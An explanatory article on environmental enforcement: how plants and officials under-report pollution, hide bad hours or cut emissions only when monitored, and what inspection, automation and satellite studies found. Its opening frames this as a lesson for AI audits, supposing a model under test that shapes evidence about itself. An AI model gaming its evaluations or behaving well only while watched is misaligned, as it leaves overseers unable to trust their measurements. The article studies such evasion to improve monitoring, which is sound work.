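# Environmental inspections, falsified emissions data and automated monitoring, with lessons for AI audits

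## How do regulators find out how much a polluter emits?

Environmental regulators limit how much pollution a factory or power plant may release and how polluted a city's air may get. To enforce these limits they need measurements, and the cheapest ones usually come from someone with a stake in the result. A factory tests its own wastewater, for example, and a city government runs the stations that measure its own air. Economists have studied how these measurements change when inspectors visit, when instruments start to report automatically (as China's city air monitors did in the early 2010s), and when outside firms check them. AI auditors face a similar problem, because a model under test can influence some of the evidence about its own behavior.

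A local government polices the polluting plant, usually through an environmental bureau that sends inspectors. A national regulator, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, oversees both. An outside auditor, a private firm paid to take measurements or certify compliance, may work for any of the three.

Of these parties, the local government is in the most awkward position, because it judges the plant and is itself judged by the national government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how the promotion of Chinese local officials depended on meeting targets. Those targets came to include cleaner air, and the same officials supplied the air-quality data. The local bureaus also had little independence, because they legally answered to the national agency but relied heavily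 on local governments for their budgets (Lin, 2008, *Enforcement of Environmental Regulation in China*).

### Pollutants, standards and charges

Much of the evidence concerns particles. PM10 means airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, and PM2.5 means those up to 2.5 micrometers. A human hair is about 70 micrometers wide, according to EPA's *Particulate Matter (PM) Basics*, or roughly 30 times the width of the largest PM2.5 particle. Monitors measure both in micrograms per cubic meter of air (µg/m3). Some particles come straight from smokestacks, fires or unpaved roads, but most form in the air from gases such as sulfur dioxide (SO2), which coal plants emit. Particle levels in the air people breathe nearby are therefore related to what a chimney emits, but they don't measure it directly. The usual measures for wastewater are chemical and biochemical oxygen demand (COD and BOD), or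 how much oxygen the waste would use up as it breaks down.

An emission standard caps what a plant may release. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) studied a cap that was tightened in July 2014. Until then, existing coal plants could emit stack gas with up to 400 milligrams of SO2 per cubic meter. The limit fell to 200 in less polluted regions and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones.

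A pollution charge puts a price on emissions. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) describe China's levy system, in which the central government set the rates and municipal authorities collected the money. Lin calculates a bill under the 2002 rules for a plant that discharges 100,000 tons of wastewater with a COD concentration of 140, against a local standard of 100. The excess is 40 percent of the standard, so the plant owes the levy on 40,000 units (0.4 × 100,000). The first 20,000 units cost 0.18 yuan each and the rest 0.05 yuan, for a total of 4,600 yuan. The plant would have paid more if all its pollutants had met their standards, because it would then have owed a flat fee of 0.05 yuan per ton, or 5,000 yuan. Later amendments fixed this. Under any pollution charge, though, a plant saves money on each unit it leaves out of its report.

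### Who takes each reading, and who can alter it

Most figures are self-reported, meaning that a plant measures or estimates its own emissions and sends the results to the regulator. In the United States, plants with a permit to discharge wastewater sample it themselves and file discharge monitoring reports, which a computer program compares with the permit. The legal text *EPA enforcement* states that a violation shown in one of these reports is enough to establish a prima facie case against the plant. Wang and Wheeler (2005) describe self-reporting, with verification by local authorities, as a universal requirement for air and water polluters in China. Self-reporting appeals to regulators because it lowers the cost of monitoring.

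Under the Chinese procedure that Lin describes, a plant forecast its emissions at the start of the year and had to revise the forecast if actual emissions differed. The local bureau compared the report with the plant's materials, output and past figures, made field inspections, and then billed the plant for the amount it had verified. A plant caught under-reporting owed the unpaid levy plus a penalty of one to three times that amount, but total penalties could not exceed 100,000 yuan, then about $13,000. The verified figure therefore combined the plant's claim with the bureau's corrections, and Lin does not treat it as a measure of true pollution.

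Companies sometimes report emissions they have estimated rather than measured. They multiply their fuel use or output by an emission factor, an average rate for equipment of that kind. EPA advises against using its own factors to determine compliance, because about half of all sources will emit more than the average.

Inspectors come from outside the plant. EPA's *Monitoring Compliance* lists interviews, record reviews, photographs and sample collection among their activities, and a visit can last from less than half a day to several weeks. Of these activities, only sampling gives the regulator a new measurement of emissions, since the records come from the plant itself. Under the US Clean Air Act, even a full evaluation includes a stack test, which directly measures the gas in the chimney, only when there is no other way to determine compliance. An inspector's sample covers only the time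 of the visit, when the plant controls what it is running. In Lin's data on 137 plants in the city of Fuzhou in 2002, plants received an average of 2.19 inspections a quarter. The most any plant received was eight, which still leaves more than 80 days of the quarter without a visit.

A government or a plant can also hire an outside auditor to measure emissions. The auditor can then alter the readings, and has a conflict of interest if the plant is the client. Price competition may add to the problem. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted Zhang Dawei, a senior official at the environment ministry, on "bad money driving out good" in the market for monitoring services.

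An ambient monitor measures the outdoor air in one place. Its readings come closest to what residents breathe, but a high reading does not identify the plant responsible, and wind can carry pollution in from elsewhere. Before automation, Chinese local bureaus collected these readings and sent them to the central authority without validation, so an official could enter a lower number or leave out the worst hours. Leaving out hours was easy because, as Greenstone and colleagues note, a daily PM10 figure required only 12 hours of data. Suppose the PM10 level was 80 µg/m3 for half the day and 160 for the other half. An official could leave out the dirtier half and report 80 instead of the true average of 120, without changing any reading.

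A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) automatically measures the gas in a smokestack. EPA's *Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems* defines it as all the equipment needed to determine a concentration or emission rate, including the equation or program that converts the analyzer's signal into a result. The conversion matters because someone has to set its parameters. In 2007, China ordered certain plants, mainly large emitters, to install these systems, and from the end of 2013 it required 14,410 firms to upload hourly readings to public websites. A CEMS keeps measuring between inspections, but it stands on the plant's premises and the plant has to maintain it. Karplus and colleagues also point out that the Chinese systems reported concentrations, not amounts. A reading of 100 milligrams of SO2 per cubic meter means 100 kilograms an hour if a million cubic meters of gas leave the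 stack in that time, and 200 kilograms if two million do.

Plants can falsify emissions data in many ways, and China's State Council prohibits several of them in the *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a regulation on environmental monitoring in force since January 2026. It bars plants from swapping samples, moving the sampling point, changing an instrument's settings without authorization, falsely labeling its status or issuing reports without taking measurements. The same prohibitions apply to the firms they hire. The regulation also forbids local officials to falsify government data or hint that others should. Plants must install cameras at their main monitoring points and connect them to the regulator's network.

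Satellite data is the hardest kind for plants and officials to manipulate, because the party being judged doesn't take the readings and can't easily alter them. For particles, the usual satellite measure is aerosol optical depth (AOD), which expresses how much light the particles in a column of air absorb or scatter. At an AOD of 1, about 37 percent of direct light from overhead gets through. NASA's *Health and Air Quality Data Pathfinder* cautions that AOD is not equivalent to PM2.5, which is a mass of particles near the ground. A thin layer of pollution close to the surface can produce the same AOD as a deep, diluted one. Satellites also can't measure AOD through clouds or in darkness.

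Attributing a satellite reading to one plant is even harder. Karplus and colleagues averaged satellite SO2 readings over a circle of 35 kilometers around each power plant. To limit contamination from neighboring plants, they kept only plants that accounted for at least half of the generating capacity inside their circle. Only 16 percent of the plants in their smokestack data qualified. For an ordinary factory in an industrial district, a satellite can show whether the area became cleaner over some months, but it can hardly show whether one chimney exceeded its limit on a given afternoon.

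### The reporting gap

Let e be a plant's true pollution over some period and r the pollution it reports. The reporting gap is

g = e − r.

Rearranged, r = e − g, so any change in reports is the change in true pollution minus the change in the gap:

Δr = Δe − Δg.

A badly chosen emission factor can cause the gap even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a plant emits 100 units and reports 80. The table shows three things that could happen after an inspection.

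| | True pollution (e) | Reported pollution (r) | Gap (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The plant cleans up | 84 | 64 | 20 |
| The plant hides more | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| The plant cleans up and hides less | 90 | 83 | 7 |

In the second and third rows the regulator receives the same report, 64, although the air improved in only one. In the last row true pollution falls by 10 and the gap between true and reported pollution falls by 13, so reports rise by 3 and the plant looks worse although it pollutes less. A plant that always reports four-fifths of its emissions would also report 64 if it cut them to 80. A researcher who treats a 20 percent fall in reported pollution as a 20 percent fall in true pollution is assuming, often without saying so, that the reported share stayed constant.

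The sizes in the table resemble published results. According to a review, *The Empirical Literature on the Enforcement of Industrial Effluent Standards*, Magat and Viscusi found in 1990 that one inspection lowered the BOD discharges of US pulp and paper mills by about 20 percent. The review stresses that the mills reported these discharges themselves. In China, Lin (2013), in *Enforcement of pollution levies in China*, found that inspections raised plants' self-reported pollution by 3.45 percent, which would raise a report of 80 to almost 83. The two results do not necessarily conflict, and neither alone shows what happened to e.

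More frequent inspections should reduce g, the gap between a plant's actual and reported emissions. A plant that pays a pollution charge saves money on each unit it doesn't report, but risks a penalty. In the model in Lin's thesis, each additional hidden unit adds more to the penalty than the one before, so the plant underreports until the expected penalty for hiding one more unit equals the charge. More frequent audits raise the expected penalty, so the plant hides less.

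Estimating the gap between reported and actual emissions requires a second measurement of the same pollution. Laplante and Rilstone compared reports from Quebec paper mills with samples from inspections and found no statistical evidence of under-reporting. However, they had only 54 observations, and this kind of comparison measures the gap only while an inspector is taking samples.

### Isolating the effect of a policy

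Readings also change with the season, the weather and the number of orders a factory has to fill, so comparing readings from before and after a policy can make it seem to have caused a change that would have happened anyway. Two research designs account for these other causes.

A regression discontinuity estimates an effect from the jump in an outcome at a cutoff. If a city automates its monitors on January 1, for example, average readings for the months before and after the switch would differ even if automation did nothing, because pollution climbs through December as people heat their homes. The researcher therefore fits one line to the daily readings before the switch and another to those after it, then compares the two lines at the switch date. If the first line ends at 90 µg/m3 and the second starts at 120, the estimated effect is 30. This works only if nothing else that affects the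 readings jumped on the same day. Greenstone and colleagues, who applied the design to 654 Chinese stations, checked that temperature, rain, humidity and wind changed smoothly across the date. Local officials might also have picked a convenient day for the switch, so the researchers ran a separate estimate for cities that automated exactly on the government's deadline.

The other design, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in places that a policy has reached with changes in places it has not. If readings rise from 100 to 130 in automated cities and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect is 20, the rise beyond the 10 that would be expected without automation. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Greenstone and colleagues compared cities that automated on January 1, 2013 with cities that did not automate in 2012 or 2013.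 To make the assumption more plausible, they also paired each station with the nearest one in the comparison group. This design can track an effect over months, whereas the discontinuity design measures only the change at the switch.

Both designs estimate Δr, the change in reports that the policy caused. Separating the change in actual emissions (Δe) from the change in the gap between emissions and reports (Δg) requires a further argument, whose strength depends on the policy. Connecting a monitor to a network does not immediately make the air dirtier, so Δe should be close to zero at the switch date, and a jump in reported pollution means that the gap has shrunk. AOD can be used to check this, because it should not jump if emissions have not changed. Inspections are harder to interpret because a plant may change both its emissions and its reports after a visit.

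## Do inspections reduce pollution, or only change what plants report?

Magat and Viscusi found that American pulp and paper mills reported 20 percent lower BOD discharges after inspections, and they estimated that the drop was permanent. The mills' wastewater could have become cleaner, or the mills could only have reported lower figures. Researchers have since tried to determine which, at first with better data on what plants report and later with measurements made by someone other than the plants.

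### Reported emissions in North America

Many American mills did not report. Only 77 of the 194 sources of BOD in EPA's database submitted discharge reports, according to *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec* (Laplante and Rilstone, 1996). Magat and Viscusi's 20 percent figure therefore describes mills that filed regularly, which may also be the mills that respond best to inspectors.

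Laplante and Rilstone ran a similar analysis on 46 of the 59 mills that operated in Quebec between 1985 and 1990. The environment ministry carried out only 54 sampling inspections in those six years, so a mill had roughly a 1.5 percent chance of one in any given month. Ministry employees said that they tried to reach as many mills as possible, which made a repeat visit less likely, and that expanding capacity could trigger a visit. Laplante and Rilstone used this information to predict each mill's chance of an inspection. They found that both the threat of a visit and actual visits lowered reported emissions. Lin puts their estimate of the reduction at about 28 percent.

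Laplante and Rilstone checked for false reports using samples that the mills took themselves while an inspector was present. They found no sign of under-reporting, but they describe the check as a very simple test. A mill that knew the ministry held a sample from May could report May honestly and still under-report for the rest of the year.

There were other reasons to believe the Quebec reports. Falsifying them was a serious crime, unionized workers were quick to inform on their employers, and the ministry could estimate a mill's pollution from its technology and output. Mills also reported BOD discharges above their legal standard in about 36 percent of months, which they would be unlikely to have done if they were falsifying freely. They could still have understated how far they exceeded it.

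Inspections also led mills to report more often. Thirteen Quebec mills had left so many months blank that Laplante and Rilstone excluded them from their main estimates and separately modeled the decision to report. If mills tend to skip their dirtiest months, an inspection that gets them to report every month will raise average reported pollution, which can mask a real improvement.

Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, studied a much larger group, 17,208 US manufacturing plants between 1987 and 2001. Their emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a national register of the chemicals that plants report releasing. Inspections under the Clean Air Act were unannounced and their timing varied across plants, so Hanna and Oliva could compare each plant's emissions before and after a visit, while allowing for trends in its industry and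 region. Reported air emissions were about 15 percent lower in the year of an inspection and the four years after it. Without this before-and-after comparison, inspected plants appeared to emit far more than uninspected ones, because regulators send inspectors to dirty plants.

Hanna and Oliva had no independent measure to check the plants' reports against, but some of their results offer indirect evidence. Plants responded strongly to inspections in industries where pollution is cheap to reduce, but not in industries where it is expensive. The cost of reducing pollution should not matter to a plant that only changes its figures, so this pattern suggests that some of the reduction was real. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the difference was no longer significant when Hanna and Oliva replaced the two groups with a continuous measure of cost.

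A bigger problem is that Hanna and Oliva's 15 percent estimate depends heavily on how they treat years for which plants filed no figures. The register covers a plant only in years when it handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, such as 10,000 pounds used in production. When a plant dropped out and later came back, Hanna and Oliva entered zero emissions for the years between. The estimated effect became slightly smaller when they instead filled the gap with the plant's lowest positive figure, and fell to zero when they interpolated between the years on either side. They suggest that plants may cut emissions for a time after an inspection and then let them rise again. But a plant that wrongly claimed to be under the threshold would leave the same gap.

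Fines may also matter more than the inspections that lead to them. In US pulp and paper data, Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines significantly reduced violations, both at the fined firm and at other firms under the same regulator, while inspections improved compliance only weakly. Hanna and Oliva, however, found no fall in emissions at plants that were fined after an inspection. The two results are compatible. Regulators often fine a plant because it has failed to clean up on schedule, so the fined plants include those for which paying the fine is cheaper than complying. Other plants under the same regulator may still take the fine as a warning.

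### Higher reports in China

Lin found the opposite in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, where inspections raised reported pollution by 3.45 percent. The estimate in the earlier thesis was larger, at 8.26 percent. Every plant in Lin's sample paid the pollution levy on its COD discharges. An earlier study of Chinese plants by Dasgupta and colleagues found that inspections lowered reported COD by 0.40 percent. Lin notes that 57 percent of the plants in that study paid no levy, and a plant that pays no levy doesn't save money by underreporting its discharges.

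Several details suggest that the inspections uncovered hidden pollution. The inspections raised reported COD, which the plants paid for, but did not significantly change reported suspended solids, which none of them paid for. In a separate analysis of the same reporting system, Lin found that an inspection made a plant about 22 percent more likely to revise its report upward. Employees of the Fuzhou environmental bureau said that most plants forecast significantly less pollution at the start of the year than they eventually paid for.

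Because inspectors visit large polluters more often, Lin used citizens' complaints, which prompt inspections, to isolate changes in the number of visits that had nothing to do with a plant's reports. This method assumes that complaints affect reports only by bringing inspectors. The assumption may not hold, since people are likely to complain when a river looks or smells worse, which may happen because the plant has actually discharged more. Lin added complaints to the equation for reported pollution and found no significant direct effect, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

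### When hiding pollution pays

A simple model shows how inspections can raise reported pollution while true pollution falls. It goes back to work by the economist Jon Harford in 1978, and Lin uses a more elaborate version. As before, e is a plant's true pollution and r is what it reports. The plant pays a charge t on each reported unit. With probability p the regulator discovers what the plant has hidden, and the plant then pays a penalty f on each hidden unit. Let b(e) be the money the plant makes when it emits e, before any charge or penalty. The plant chooses e and r to maximize

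b(e) − t·r − p·f·(e − r).

Reporting one more unit of emissions costs the plant t and saves it an expected penalty of pf. If pf is less than t, the plant does best by hiding everything, and each unit it emits has an expected cost of pf. If pf is greater than t, the plant does best by reporting everything, and each unit costs t. The plant therefore cuts pollution as if each unit cost the smaller of t and pf.

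Suppose the charge is 1 and the penalty is 5. At an inspection probability of 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the plant hides its pollution and treats each unit as costing 0.5. At a probability of 0.25, the expected penalty is 1.25, which is more than the charge, so the plant reports honestly and pays 1 per unit. The table applies these numbers to an imaginary plant that would emit 100 units if pollution were free, 75 if each unit cost 0.5, and 50 if each cost 1.

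| Inspection probability (p) | Expected penalty (pf) | Cost to the plant per unit | True pollution (e) | Reported pollution (r) | Gap (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 62.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, reported pollution rises from zero to 50 units while true pollution falls by a third. A regulator who saw only the reports would conclude that inspections had made things worse. Raising the probability to 0.40 has no further effect, because the plant already reports honestly and would cut pollution further only if the charge were higher.

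The model assumes that the plant cares only about expected cost and knows how likely an inspection is. It also assumes that this probability doesn't depend on what the plant reports, and that an inspection reveals everything the plant has hidden. The charge and the penalty are each constant per unit, so the plant reports either nothing or everything.

Lin's thesis drops this last assumption by making the penalty rise with each additional unit a plant hides. Plants then report part of their pollution, as real plants do. Such a plant pays t to emit and report one more unit, so it abates until its marginal benefit from emitting equals t. Inspections no longer affect that decision.

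As inspections become more frequent, this plant at first reports nothing and reduces its pollution, because the expected penalty is the only thing that makes polluting expensive. Once its emissions fall to the level that the charge alone would produce, more inspections lead it to report a larger share of them without changing how much it pollutes, until it reports everything. Lin interprets the Fuzhou data in a similar way, as showing that inspections were effective at verifying reports but not at reducing pollution.

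### Why true pollution could rise

The simple model also leaves out the lower levy rate for large discharges. If inspections pushed a plant's reported COD above 20,000 units, the charge on each additional unit fell from 0.18 to 0.05 yuan, so the plant had less reason to cut its discharges.

In Lin's model, such a plant jumps from below the threshold to above it when the probability of inspection reaches a critical level. In an invented example that satisfies the model's conditions, a plant just before this point emits 22,000 units, reports 14,000 and hides 8,000. Just after it, the plant emits 27,000 units, reports 26,000 and hides 1,000. Its levy rises from 2,520 to 3,900 yuan, but it no longer risks a large penalty. The gap between actual and reported emissions shrinks by 7,000 units, while actual emissions grow by 5,000. Plants whose emissions would stay below the threshold even at the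 lower rate never make the jump, so the earlier result holds for them.

The possible increase in pollution in Fuzhou is a prediction of the model. No one measured whether it happened, and Lin had no independent data on true pollution. Only some of the plants could have been affected, because 62 percent of those in the sample already paid the lower rate.

The legal penalty plus the unpaid levy, f, was between two and four times t. By the simple model, honest reporting should have been cheaper once the chance of detection exceeded a threshold between 25 and 50 percent. Fuzhou's plants received more than two inspections a quarter on average, which should have been enough to deter false reporting if each visit revealed what the plants had hidden.

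A visit probably revealed much less than that. Laplante and Rilstone observe that an inspector can't check a mill's earlier reports, because the wastewater from previous months has already left the area. The model's p, the probability that the regulator discovers hidden pollution, can therefore be low even when inspectors come often. The ceiling on total penalties also weakened the incentive to report honestly, because a plant that had hidden enough to reach the ceiling paid nothing extra for hiding more. Lin leaves the ceiling out of the model, so the model may overstate how well Chinese inspections worked.

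These differences help explain why the North American and Chinese results have opposite signs. The United States and Canada mainly enforced limits on pollution, and a plant there risked far more by lying than by admitting a violation. If plants' reports were roughly honest to begin with, inspections could lower reported pollution only by lowering actual emissions. In Fuzhou, plants were hiding part of their pollution to save money, and inspections led them to report some of it. Lin's results are therefore compatible with the North American ones, but they show that a fall in reported pollution is good evidence of cleaner production only where plants have little reason to hide it.

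### Violations and emissions in Norway

*The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* (Telle 2008) followed about 90 Norwegian plants in polluting industries from 1990 to 2004. Its data include violations recorded by inspectors and emissions reported by the plants, so the two can be compared. Officials checked the emissions figures against data on energy and materials use and queried inconsistencies, which made the figures harder to falsify than ordinary self-reports.

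Telle first estimated each plant's probability of being inspected in a given year, based on its official risk class, its size and the result of its last inspection. He then tested whether plants with a higher probability committed fewer serious violations and emitted less. A 1 percent increase in the probability of inspection lowered the likelihood of a serious violation by about 3 percent. In this sample, raising the probability from 55 to about 55.6 percent would have cut the share of inspections that found a serious violation from 4 to roughly 3.9 percent. Emissions per unit of output did not fall. The estimated effect on greenhouse gases, acids, particles and ozone-forming gases was slightly positive and not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

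One explanation is that inspectors paid more attention to paperwork than to emissions. A Norwegian emission permit limits pollution and also requires the plant to maintain internal routines and audit systems. Telle notes that the authority seems to emphasize the routines and audit systems. One reason is that permits allow emissions to vary over a day or a year, so a reading taken during a visit is weak evidence of compliance. Another is that a plant with poor routines is more likely to have an accident later. But with this emphasis, a plant that wants to satisfy its inspectors will improve its routines first. The limits may also have been so generous that plants would have met them without inspections.

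A third possibility, which Telle raises in a footnote, is that a greater threat of inspection makes plants report more of their emissions while their actual emissions stay the same or fall. If actual emissions fall, fuller reporting could hide the drop and leave reported pollution flat. Officials check reports against energy use, which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

The result on violations has limits too. Inspectors can find violations only at plants they visit, and serious violations were rare, with fewer than 35 cases in 680 plant-years. Telle's method also assumes that last year's inspection affects this year's violations only by changing the chance of another visit. When he relaxed this assumption by including the results of the last inspection directly, the estimate barely changed but became far too imprecise to be statistically significant.

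A small randomized experiment by the Norwegian environmental agency avoids some of these problems. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that inspectors who audited firms on site found more violations than firms disclosed when they audited themselves. The agency assigned the two kinds of audit at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to inspectors visiting worse firms. This is direct evidence that firms under-reported violations, even in a country where one might expect candid reports.

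In the same experiment, Telle found that announcing more frequent audits did not improve compliance, but an actual audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance. This fits poorly with the earlier study, in which the threat alone seemed to matter. Perhaps firms didn't believe the announcement, or perhaps they learned from the auditor what they were doing wrong. Norwegian plants also pay for their own inspections, and the median bill for the most common types at the highest-risk plants was about 15,000 euros. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, report that the authorities seldom fined the violators they detected, so for many plants this bill may have been the main penalty.

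### Random inspections in Gujarat

The strongest test of whether more inspections reduce pollution comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They used a pollution survey independent of the regulator's inspections, so their measure did not rely on what plants reported. Because the plants were chosen at random, the other plants show what would have happened without the extra inspections.

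The regulator used recently retired staff for the additional work, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. The number of inspections rose from about two to four per plant a year. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policy, every plant in the treatment group was inspected in the first quarter of the year and then had a 66 percent chance of another inspection in each remaining quarter. That comes to about three a year. Officials had no say in which plants received these visits, so they could not favor a plant by leaving it off the schedule.

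3ie's preliminary results showed that the extra visits led to more citations for violations. But Duflo and colleagues found that compliance with pollution standards increased only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to which plants received the extra visits. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it focused on the plants it believed to be the worst. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they went largely to plants that officials had seen little reason to inspect, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators there.

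To compare inspections assigned by the regulator with inspections assigned at random, the researchers modeled a regulator that receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction. They estimated the model using the experiment and then simulated different policies. In the simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This result depends on the model because the experiment randomized only the extra visits.

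A small example shows how choosing targets can make such a difference, even with poor information. If 10 of 100 plants would each cut their pollution by 11 units after a visit and the other 90 by only 1, a random visit would reduce pollution by 2 units on average. If officials picked one of those 10 plants half the time, the average would rise to 6. With perfect information, it would be 11.

Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator in Gujarat had poor information about plants' pollution, but enough to choose which plants to inspect much better than random selection would. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, because officials would know where to send the inspectors they already have.

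## Does pollution fall only while someone is measuring?

A plant can satisfy a regulator without falsifying anything if it runs cleanly while someone measures and returns to normal afterwards. The reading is correct for that day and misleads only because the regulator treats the day as typical.

Suppose a monitor operates on a share s of days, and pollution averages e_on on those days and e_off on the others. The record shows e_on, but the true average is s·e_on + (1 − s)·e_off. The reporting gap is therefore

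g = (1 − s)(e_off − e_on).

If a monitor operates one day in six, and PM2.5 averages 14 µg/m3 on those days and 15.2 on the rest, the recorded average is 14 but residents breathe an average of 15, a gap of 1 µg/m3 (5/6 × 1.2). To detect such a gap, researchers need readings from the days when the regulator was not measuring.

### Month-long inspections in China

In December 2015, China's central government began sending inspection teams to the provinces in response to severe air pollution. By the end of 2017 they had visited all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland. Provinces learned the details of a visit no more than six weeks before it began. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, report that each team stayed about a month, inspected firms without warning and took complaints from residents. The campaign punished more than 29,000 companies and imposed 1.4 billion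 yuan in fines.

Karplus and Wu studied what 973 coal power plants in six provinces did before, during and after these visits, using data from 2014 to 2018. They used hourly SO2 readings from the ambient monitor nearest each plant because few plants had a CEMS in the smokestack when the inspections began. In Henan province, the ambient readings corresponded strongly with smokestack readings. But other factories near a monitor also emit SO2 and had the same reason to clean up, so they may account for part of any fall in the readings.

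A 2020 working paper compared plants in inspected cities with plants in cities that inspectors were not visiting in that round, reweighting the comparison group to resemble the inspected plants in location, ownership and earlier pollution. SO2 fell by about 22 to 24 percent (25 to 27 log points) while the inspectors were present, and returned to its earlier level within 24 to 36 weeks. Wu (2023), in *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, later estimated a fall of 35 to 39 percent and also found that pollution gradually returned to its earlier level.

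About 80 percent of plants had installed a scrubber, a device that removes SO2 from the exhaust gas, before the inspectors came. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. To check whether plants had just produced less electricity, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides (NOx), which rise and fall with output at plants that don't filter them. NOx fell by only 3 to 7 percent during the visits, so most of the SO2 reduction must have come from plants turning their scrubbers on. Afterwards, NOx stayed 3 to 6 percent above its earlier level for almost six months, which suggests that plants had postponed some production. In *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, an environmental bureau chief in Chengdu says that polluters don't behave when inspectors aren't around.

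Pollution rebounded faster at some plants than at others. State-owned plants that answer to the provincial or national government outrank the city officials who are supposed to police them. These plants cut pollution about as much as the others during a visit, but their pollution rose faster in the first eleven weeks or so afterwards. The faster rebound in this group came from plants with scrubbers. Karplus and Wu suggest that a scrubber makes a plant look compliant, but regulators can't easily tell whether it is running. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019), an earlier version of the study, adds that plants that drew complaints from residents cut pollution more during the visit but also returned to normal faster.

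The central government could have seen SO2 rising again, because the ambient monitors reported to it automatically, so a lack of information can't explain the rebound. Karplus and Wu suggest, but do not test, two explanations. The government may have been reluctant to keep bypassing local officials to punish firms, or it may have launched the campaign partly to show effort and deflect blame.

Other studies of the same campaign disagree about how much it achieved. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the improvement in city air persisted after the inspectors left, mainly for PM10 and SO2. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports lower PM10, PM2.5 and carbon monoxide but no significant effect on SO2. These results don't directly contradict the findings on power plants, since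 city air also depends on traffic, heating and other industry, but they are a reason not to assume that every improvement vanished.

The government repeated the inspections about two years later. According to Wu, the effect was weaker the second time because plants had learned how seriously to take the campaign. The central government's direct attention to plants that outrank city officials may have made the improvement last longer.

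In late 2018, a US government shutdown sent nearly 600 EPA pollution inspectors home for more than a month. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) examined more than 200 coal-fired power plants and found that they emitted 15 to 20 percent more particle pollution during the shutdown. Emissions returned to normal once the inspectors went back to work.

### A published calendar in the United States

Inspectors visit only occasionally, and pollution may change around their visits for many reasons. A fixed monitoring schedule allows a cleaner test. Many American particle monitors draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, EPA lets some sites sample only every third or sixth day, and for years it published the dates in advance.

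*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) uses satellite readings of aerosol optical depth to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The data cover 1,193 sites that sampled the air once every six days between 2001 and 2013. Sampling on this schedule falls equally often on each day of the week, and weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so the two sets of days should look alike unless people responded to the schedule. The satellite readings were 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

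The gap was much larger than average where a county risked penalties for its pollution. EPA classifies a county as "nonattainment" if its pollution exceeds the national standard. Its factories then face stricter permits, and the state can lose highway funding. Zou found a gap of more than 7 percent when PM2.5 in the previous month had exceeded 15 µg/m3, the annual standard at the time, and a gap close to zero when recent air quality was good.

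Several placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, support the link to the calendar:

- Sites that sample every day showed no gap on the six-day cycle.
- More than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants mostly followed the same calendar, but no legal limit depended on their readings. They showed no gap either.
- At 490 sites where the government retired a six-day monitor, the gap had been about 2.1 percent. It closed after the monitor was gone.

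After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on what would have been its sampling days and hardly changed on other days. If factories had been shifting work away from sampling days, pollution on the other days should have fallen once the monitor was gone. Zou concludes that polluters occasionally cut emissions on monitored days, and that pollution on unmonitored days was roughly what it would have been without the sampling schedule.

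It is less certain who reduced pollution on monitored days. EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cutting its emissions if its neighbors don't cut theirs. Local governments have more reason to act and better information, since they run the monitors and forecast the air quality. They also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when the forecast is bad. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were about 10 percent more likely to start on a day when the particle monitors were running. Earlier research in San Francisco found that the warnings reduced traffic by 3 to 3.5 percent.

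The warnings are the most direct evidence that officials responded to the monitoring calendar, but they account for only a small part of the pollution gap. The calendar influenced about 100 warnings over ten years, far too few to lower average pollution at hundreds of sites. Factories probably contributed more to the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-products plants, which use only about 60 percent of their capacity and can easily move work to another day. Rescheduling would be expensive for a coal power plant, which runs around the clock. The pattern is consistent with factories adjusting production, but no one observed them doing it.

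### Monitors that miss the worst days

Officials can lower the recorded average without reducing pollution by switching a monitor off when they expect bad air. US rules typically require each monitor to collect 75 percent of its scheduled samples in a quarter. A monitor that samples daily can therefore miss 22 days out of 90, and EPA generally ignores the missing days when it calculates the average.

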